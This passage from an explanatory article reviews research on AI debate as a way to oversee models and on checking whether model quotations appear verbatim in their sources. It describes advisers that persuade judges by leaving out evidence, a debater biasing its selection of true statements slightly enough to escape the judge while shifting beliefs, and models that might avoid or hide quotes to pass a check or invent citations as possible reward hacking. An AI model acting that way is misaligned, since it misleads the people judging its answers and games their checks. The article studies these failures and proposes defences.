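Asking more questions doesn't fully solve the problem. If an adviser shows no evidence against its answer, the judge can't tell whether the story contains none or the adviser left it out. A better quote tool wouldn't help either, because it checks only the passages the adviser shows.

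When the researchers generated more versions of each adviser's argument and kept the most convincing one, advisers with the wrong answer benefited more than advisers with the right one, and the judge's accuracy fell. In debates, the judge's accuracy rose as the debaters became more persuasive.

### Can an opponent supply the missing quote?

In the example about Mara, a debater on the other side only has to quote "By morning she was on board again" to correct the first speaker. The judge doesn't need to guess what the first speaker left out, and the quote tool now helps the honest side. Debate's large advantage over a single adviser is good evidence that this often works.

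It works only if the opponent finds the right passage, and in the failed debates opponents often didn't. The table gives the share of wrong decisions that each problem contributed to. A decision could have several causes, so the columns don't add up to 100 per cent.

| Problem | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| The judge could not get key evidence from a wrong adviser | 74% | Not applicable |
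| The correct side chose poor quotes | 13% | 67% |
| The correct side did not properly answer its opponent | Not applicable | 26% |
| Quotes could not easily show the correct answer | 5% | 26% |
| The judge misread the exchange or missed key evidence | 11% | 25% |
| The correct answer was only implicit in the story | 4% | 14% |

Poor quotes from the debater arguing for the correct answer contributed to a wrong decision in about 8% of debates. Often this debater didn't use a passage in the story that proved the answer or refuted the opponent. Some debaters repeated old quotes when they needed new ones.

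A better debater could avoid many of these errors. Human judges were less accurate in a separate experiment with weaker debaters, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, than they were with GPT-4-Turbo. Today's models are far more capable than these three, so they would probably miss fewer decisive passages. They may also be better at finding passages that make a wrong answer look right.

Some answers can't be shown with a short quote, however good the debater is. A character's motive, for example, may emerge only from the whole story. Menick and colleagues give a similar example, the claim that no US president was ever an AI researcher. To prove this with quotes, a model would have to go through every president's career. Debate can help because if an opponent finds no counterexample, the judge has some reason to accept the claim. How strong that reason is depends on how well the opponent searched.

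Both debaters also had the complete story, which determined the correct answer. An opponent who can quote only from the manufacturer's website can't show that the company invented its trial results, because exposing a false source requires access to other sources. Khan and colleagues leave open how well their method would work with a large body of published research.

### Tests on other tasks and with other judges

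*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison on nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and the adviser, and four language models acted as judges. Three of the tasks came with an article that the judge could not see, and a tool marked passages as verified if they appeared in the article.

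Debate again gave better results than a single adviser. On the tasks with an article, judges also did better with debate than with no help, except for Gemma 7B, the weakest model. But every judge did best when it could read the article. A debate is therefore a poor substitute for the source when the judge has time to read it, and is more useful when the material is too long or too difficult for the judge.

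Kenton and colleagues doubt that Khan and colleagues' results show much about debate itself. Since judges did better with quotes alone than with quotes and arguments, the quote tool may have contributed more than the arguing. Extra rounds didn't improve accuracy in the earlier debates either, which suggests that the debaters gained little from criticising each other. The objection weakens the case for argument, but it doesn't explain why two debaters with a quote tool beat one adviser with the same tool. The second debater's quotes may be the reason.

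On tasks without a hidden article, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. Kenton and colleagues examined 24 failed debates on such tasks, all with their strongest judge. On a logic task, the judge's own reasoning caused 11 of the 12 failures, even though the losing debater had often identified the flaw in its opponent's argument.

The researchers also let the adviser choose which answer to defend. This is closer to how an ordinary chatbot behaves, since it usually tries to give the right answer but is sometimes wrong. The adviser chose correctly 88 per cent of the time on the tasks with an article. Judges found it about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong, so their approval gave little indication of which answers to trust.

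Adding an opponent made judges much better at rejecting wrong answers but somewhat worse at accepting right ones. On the tasks with an article, judges were more accurate overall with a single adviser, probably because 88 of every 100 answers were correct, so an opponent had far more right answers to cast doubt on than wrong ones to expose. Whether an opponent is worth adding therefore depends on how often the first model is wrong and how much harm its errors do.

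### Debates about real claims

An advantage of science-fiction stories is that judges hold no opinions about them. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used 121 claims about COVID-19 and recruited judges with either mainstream or sceptical views. GPT-4o played the debaters and the adviser, and was given reference sources to cite. The judges took part in 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

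Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent. With a single adviser, it fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent. The researchers' detailed figures show that this small drop is the net result of two large, opposite changes.

| Adviser's position | Sessions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 218 | 61.9% | 83.9% |
| Wrong | 230 | 60.9% | 37.4% |

In one experiment, an adviser who could cite sources moved judges about as far towards a false answer as towards a true one. In 140 sessions, the judge started with the right answer and the adviser argued against it. Only 49.3 per cent of these sessions ended with the right answer. The experiment did not compare verified with unverified quotes, so it shows the effect of a persuasive adviser with citations, not the effect of quotes alone.

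Debate's advantage was 15.2 percentage points for judges with mainstream beliefs and 4.7 points for sceptics, a difference that could be due to chance.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater and adviser. The topics were ten little-known scientific and technological developments, and the debaters had no special source to quote from. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after a debate. It did not clearly change after a session with a single adviser, going from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

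Model judges gave mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent after the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though the fall could be due to chance. A developer who plans to have one model find missing quotes and another weigh them should therefore test the second model first. Having several model judges deliberate or vote did not reliably help, but weighting people's votes by confidence raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

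Other work suggests that the judge's skill is a limit. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 study that compared debate with three other kinds of oversight. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in skill, but all four became less reliable as the supervised system grew stronger. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that the two models work together to reduce their disagreement to a simpler question that the judge can check. It reports that judges' accuracy improved by an average of 12.9 per cent. For quotes, both models could agree on the one passage that would settle their disagreement and show it to the judge in context.

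### Bias that no single quote reveals

An opponent who wins every argument about the facts may still not stop a debater from selecting true statements one-sidedly. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that many sets of true statements can lead a judge to the same correct verdict. A debater can choose among these sets, and so influence what the judge believes about other matters.

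Suppose two models debate whether a drug lowers blood pressure, and it does. The winning model could quote trial reports from several companies, or only reports from one company that happen to include praise for its brand. The verdict is correct and every quote is accurate in both cases. But if the model always does the latter, the judge may have a much better opinion of that company after 50 debates.

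Holland and colleagues analyse the problem mathematically for a type of debate in which one model reports a probability at each step and the other can challenge it. The judge rejects a report only if it is too far from the truth, so a debater can bias every report slightly in the same direction without losing. When the bias is small, the information this conveys about a hidden question is proportional to the number of rounds and to the square of the bias. A debater that halves its bias to avoid detection therefore needs about four times as many rounds to convey as much.

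Their remedy is for the judge to test each report separately and also look for consistent deviations over several rounds, which adds to the judge's work. It limits only the strategy they analysed, and they have not shown that language models behave this way. But the same approach would suit quotes. A developer could record which companies, authors or positions a model quotes over hundreds of answers and compare them with the sources the model had available. In the example, the developer would see that one company supplied nearly all the quotes, although every quote had passed its check.

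## How much false attribution a check removes

### How often AI assistants misquote the news

In February 2025, the BBC published a test of four AI assistants: ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity. It gave them access to its website, asked them questions about the news, and told them to use BBC articles where possible. The test used 100 news stories for each assistant, according to Computing's *BBC releases damning research into AI news accuracy*. BBC journalists reviewed the answers. According to Nieman Lab, 13 per cent of the quotes attributed to BBC articles were altered or did not appear in the article.

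The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran a larger test with the BBC and published the results in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 organisations in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers from the free versions of the same assistants. Of these, 1,053 contained direct quotes. The journalists judged whether the quotes matched the cited source and named the right speaker, and called a problem significant if it made a material difference.

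| Assistant | Answers with quotes | Significant problem with the quotes | Lesser problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 290 | 20.3% | 35.5% |
| ChatGPT | 262 | 10.7% | 24.8% |
| Perplexity | 311 | 10.6% | 25.7% |
| Copilot | 190 | 4.2% | 22.6% |
| All four | 1,053 | 12.2% | 27.6% |

The EBU's overall figure of 12.2 per cent is a share of answers, so it can't be compared directly with the BBC's 13 per cent, which is a share of quotes. If every answer had three quotes and errors were independent, a problem in 12.2 per cent of answers would mean a problem in about 4 per cent of quotes.

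A quote check would catch many of these errors, but not all. When asked about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity quoted a union leader as saying that her members "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions". The BBC article has her saying they "can't afford to have savage pay cuts", so a string search would not find the quote. ChatGPT attributed the words "balanced and fair", about a minerals deal, to Volodymyr Zelensky, but one of his ministers said them. Those words are in the cited source, so a string search would miss the error.

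The assistants in the EBU test date from May and June 2025, and newer studies don't give a rate for quotes. Markowska (2026) reports in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* that in a Polish replication with 60 questions per assistant, 46 per cent of answers had at least one significant problem of some kind, compared with 45 per cent in the EBU test. The invented quotes that newspapers and publishers printed in 2026 show that the problem persists, but not how common it is.

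### Misquotes by models that have the text

In a more recent veterinary study, *VetScore*, Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026) gave six models 67 questions, each with up to ten research articles, and told them to support every claim with excerpts from the articles. A program searched for each of the 12,653 excerpts on the lines the model had cited. Gemini 3.1 Pro then sorted the excerpts that didn't match into formatting differences, faithful paraphrases and inventions.

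| Model | Exact match on the cited lines | Match, allowing ellipses and formatting differences | Wholly or partly invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93.3% | 98.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.5% | 96.6% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 84.4% | 93.8% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.2% | 96.5% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 71.4% | 91.0% | 1.9% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 41.5% | 62.1% | 14.5% |

The rest are faithful paraphrases, which don't mislead anyone about the facts but do attribute wording to the source that isn't in it. The last column is approximate, because Gemini agreed with the researchers on only 89 of 100 excerpts they had sorted by hand.

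For five of the six models, invented quotes were rare, and most quotes that failed the check had a harmless cause. How a system should handle a failed quote therefore depends on the model as well as the check.

### What to do with a quote that fails

Suppose a source says "The drug did not reduce mortality in adults over 65." A model writes:

> The drug saves lives in older patients. The trial found "a one-third reduction in deaths among the elderly".

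If the software deletes only the quote that failed the check, the user still sees the false claim, "The drug saves lives in older patients," but not the invented quote that might have made a careful reader suspicious. Removing every false quote in this way can leave an answer just as wrong as before.

Deleting the claim along with the quote avoids this. *How I Caught My LLM Fabricating Its Own Evidence* describes how a developer named Kim did this with a database of facts about trade and tariffs. Each fact had to come with a sentence from a news article, and the software now rejects any fact whose sentence doesn't exactly match the article's text. When Kim ran the same check on facts already in the database, more than 500 documents needed cleaning up. In 122 of them, the model had joined separate sentences into one quote.

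Deleting whatever fails a strict rule can also remove good material. *GRACE* (2026), a set of questions about Canadian law, discards a question if its quotes match only partly or not at all. But it accepts a quote assembled from separate passages if every piece is in the act, because the model often joined the opening words of a provision to the relevant subparagraph, and this is a legitimate way to quote a statute. Kim's rule would have rejected those quotes.

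Some quotes fail the check for reasons unrelated to the model. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) describes a database of plant and animal traits in which 90.12 per cent of 5.4 million quotes matched the stored text. Of the 536,231 failures, 37 per cent concerned a single trait. The program searched only one database field, so it missed some genuine quotes from text stored elsewhere. Deleting every claim with a failed quote would also have removed the claims those genuine quotes supported.

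Deleting a sentence because its quote fails the check can make an answer more dangerous. Suppose an answer reads "Adults can take this drug. Pregnant women should not," and the quote for the second sentence fails because of a scanning error. Deleting that sentence leaves advice that could harm a pregnant woman. The software should at least tell the user that it has removed something.

*OpenNovelty*, a system that assesses whether a paper's ideas are new, changes a verdict of "can refute" to "cannot refute" when no verified quote shows that an earlier paper had the same idea. This favours the paper under review. "Unknown" would be more accurate, because a quote that fails the check doesn't show that the idea is new.

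Marking the quote leaves the decision to the user. Eve, the legal AI product, labels quotes it can't find, with an instruction to check the document. This is reasonable for lawyers, who have the file and a duty to get it right, but someone asking a chatbot a casual question is much less likely to check.

The software can also ask the model again. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* mentions a method that rewrites unsupported claims until every sentence has a supporting citation. Before trying again, a developer should make sure the model has the whole source. Kim had been cutting articles to a few thousand characters, and when the supporting sentence came after the cut, the model invented one.

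If the model still has no evidence, it can decline to answer, but few models do so unprompted. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), only two models ever declined to give a reference. One of them, Claude Opus 4.8, had the lowest rate of invented references, partly because it answered only about half the time. If that rate is 10.2 per cent, the bottom of the study's range, about one in five of the answers it gave contained an invented reference.

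For most products, the best approach is probably to ask the model once more, with the full source, and if the quote still fails the check, to remove both the claim and the quote and tell the user.

### The calculation

Suppose a system produces 1,000 quotes, of which 60 are invented. That rate is close to the 6.2 per cent of Qwen3.5's excerpts that didn't match even after allowing for ellipses and formatting, if paraphrases in quotation marks count as inventions. Suppose also that the check wrongly accepts 1 per cent of invented quotes and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of real ones.

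- Of the 60 invented quotes, 1 per cent pass, which is 0.6 of a quote on average.
- Of the 940 genuine quotes, 95 per cent pass, which is 893. The other 47 are lost.

About 894 quotes pass, and the share of invented ones falls from 6 per cent to 0.07 per cent, or about one in 1,500.

For N quotes, let r be the share that are invented, a the false acceptance rate and b the false rejection rate. Then:

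invented quotes that pass = N × r × a

genuine quotes lost = N × (1 − r) × b

invented share of the quotes that pass = r × a / [r × a + (1 − r) × (1 − b)]

A looser rule might accept 20 per cent of the invented quotes and reject only 1 per cent of the genuine ones.

| | Strict rule (a = 1%, b = 5%) | Looser rule (a = 20%, b = 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Invented quotes that pass | 0.6 | 12 |
| Genuine quotes that pass | 893 | 930.6 |
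| Genuine quotes lost | 47 | 9.4 |
| Invented share of passing quotes | 0.07% | 1.3% |

The looser rule keeps about 38 more genuine quotes than the strict rule but lets through about 11 more invented ones. The strict rule is therefore better if showing an invented quote does more than 3.3 times as much harm as losing a genuine one, as it almost certainly does in journalism, law and medicine.

These error rates are assumptions, and a developer has to measure them. The false acceptance rate depends on what the false quotes look like. An approximate rule will reject nearly every quote that a model made up, but may accept most of those that only drop a "not". A developer who tests the check only on made-up quotes will therefore get a low rate that doesn't apply to altered ones.

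The false rejection rate can also be much higher than 5 per cent. In *TenetBench*, where a judge model had to quote from answers, the verbatim rule rejected at least 25.6 per cent of the faithful fragments. At that rate, the check would reject about 241 of the 940 genuine quotes, and four out of five rejected quotes would be genuine.

False alarms also make up a larger share of the failures as models improve. If only 2 in 1,000 quotes are invented, as with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strict rule still rejects about 50 genuine quotes along with the 2 invented ones. Deleting every claim with a failed quote would then do more harm than good in many applications, so it would make sense to look for the cause of the failure first.

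### Retries, unchecked quotes and leftover claims

Each retry gives the model another chance to get an invented quote past the check, so a retry limit matters most when the matching rule is loose. If the model has no evidence and invents a new quote every time, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes is 1 − (1 − a)ᵏ, where a is the chance that a single invented quote passes. With five attempts, this is 4.9 per cent under the strict rule and 67 per cent under the looser one. Of the 60 invented quotes, about 3 would reach users under the strict rule, compared with 0.6 with a single attempt, and about 40 under the looser rule, compared with 12.

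Quotes that skip the check can do more damage than quotes that pass it by mistake. If a share u of the quotes are never tested, because they are too short or the source is unavailable, and the system shows them anyway, the number of invented quotes that reach the user is

N × r × [u + (1 − u) × a]

If the system skips 10 per cent of the quotes, and invented ones are as common among those as among the rest, 6.5 invented quotes remain under the strict rule, about 11 times as many as when it checks every quote. Lowering the false acceptance rate from 1 per cent to zero would hardly change this number, so a developer should first find out how many quotes the system skips.

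The calculation also covers only the quotes. If each quote accompanies one claim and the system deletes failed quotes but keeps the claims, it removes 59.4 invented quotes and leaves 59.4 claims that never had a genuine quote to support them. Another 47 claims lose a genuine quote, and the user can't tell the two groups apart.

A quote that passes the check may still not fully support its claim. In the clinical-guideline study by Zhang and colleagues, matching quotes fully supported between 33.8 and 79.0 per cent of the claims they accompanied, depending on the model. At those rates, between 188 and 591 of the 893 claims with genuine quotes would lack full support from those quotes.

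### How a check can change what models write

A check can change the answers users see even if the model doesn't adapt to it. Suppose a system generates several answers and shows one in which every quote passes. If each quote has a 95 per cent chance of passing, an answer with one quote passes 95 per cent of the time, an answer with ten quotes 60 per cent of the time, and an answer with no quotes always. The system will therefore tend to show answers with fewer quotes. It will also tend to show shorter quotes, because the model has fewer chances to miscopy them.

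A model may also adapt to the check if developers train it to pass or keep telling it which quotes failed. It could quote three words it is likely to get right where a full sentence is needed, paraphrase where it used to quote, or copy a passage without quotation marks so that the program never tests it.

There is evidence that models do similar things, but not that a check causes them. Most of the models Zhang and colleagues tested supported their claims better when the prompt asked for quotes that covered every point, so what a model quotes depends partly on its instructions. It is conjecture that a check makes quotes shorter. In Kartáč and colleagues' test, Mistral Small paraphrased about 23 per cent of its excerpts but still presented them as excerpts, so a check would have caught them. The US broadcaster NPR, which took part in the EBU study, found an answer in which Perplexity mixed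 direct quotes with paraphrases and left out the quotation marks. No quote check was involved, so this shows only that unmarked quotes occur.

The closest evidence on pressure concerns invented references. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to 12 open models. Some were base models, which have only learned to predict text, and others had further training to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. Asking for citations sharply raised the rate of invented references in the models with further training, but not in the base models. The effect was 47.8 percentage points larger in the models with further training. Asking for a longer answer had a much smaller effect, so length alone doesn't explain the result.

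Naboulsi also trained a simple scoring model on surface features of citations, with no information about whether the cited works existed. It gave a higher score to the output of the models with further training 86 per cent of the time, mainly because that output contained more citations. An evaluator who counts references without looking them up could therefore reward made-up citations. But the experiment didn't change the reward during training, and Naboulsi concludes that fake citations are "possibly, but not proven" to be a form of reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure is meant to track. The models may just have been following the instruction to cite.

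A quote check removes the reward for inventing quotes, but it can also reward a model for avoiding them. A developer can watch for this by tracking how many claims have a quote and how long the quotes are, alongside the verbatim rate. If the verbatim rate rises while the number of quotes per answer falls, the model may be avoiding quotes to pass the check. A program can find unmarked quotes by searching the model's own prose for long runs of words that also occur in the source.

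### What readers do with quotes

Quote checks are meant to help readers, but most of the studies measure only the quotes. Zhang and colleagues argue that exact quotes would let busy clinicians verify an answer without opening the guideline. This is plausible, since reading two sentences takes less time than searching a chapter, but the study didn't time clinicians or record whether they read the quotes. In the debate experiments by Khan and colleagues, most of the human judges surveyed said they relied mainly on quotes. Those judges had a question to answer and couldn't read the story, so they had far more reason to read the quotes than an ordinary user does.

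Kartáč and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, by Ding and colleagues and by Li and Aral, as evidence that citations can also make users less critical of an answer, whether or not the citations are correct. Zhang and colleagues cite 2024 work by Venkit and colleagues in which readers often treated a citation as proof. They also cite a randomised study of clinicians' trust by Carl and colleagues (2025), but the system in that study pointed to whole guideline sections, so the study can't show what quotes add.

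The answers that look best sourced may need the most checking. Forum AI, a startup that tests chatbots, asked four of them more than 3,100 questions about the news and reported in May 2026 that the answers with the "strongest-looking citations" were the most likely to contain hidden factual errors. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* notes that the company graded the answers with its own AI model, so the finding needs confirmation.

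A "verified" label could add to the problem if users take it to mean that the claim is true. Eve's green label means only that the quote matches the document word for word. The debate experiments give some reason for concern, because some model judges accepted even quotes marked as unverified. None of these studies tested whether a label on a quote raises people's trust in the claim beside it. Until someone does, a label such as "These words appear in the source" is safer than "Verified", because it describes what the program tested.

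None of these studies compared the same system with and without a quote check. Kim's clean-up shows that a check can find many bad quotes, but it had no control group and didn't measure how many errors remained. In the debate experiments, judges had the quote tool whether they heard one adviser or two debaters. The calculation above therefore estimates how many invented quotes a check removes, not how many false beliefs it prevents.

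An experiment could test how readers are affected by a label saying that the quotes passed the check. Three groups would read the same answers, one without quotes, one with unlabelled quotes, and one with labelled quotes. Some of the answers would contain false claims beside genuine quotes that don't support them. The researchers could record how long readers take, whether they read the quotes, and how many of the false claims they accept. If readers accepted more false claims with labelled quotes than with unlabelled ones, the label would be harmful even though every quote had passed the check.
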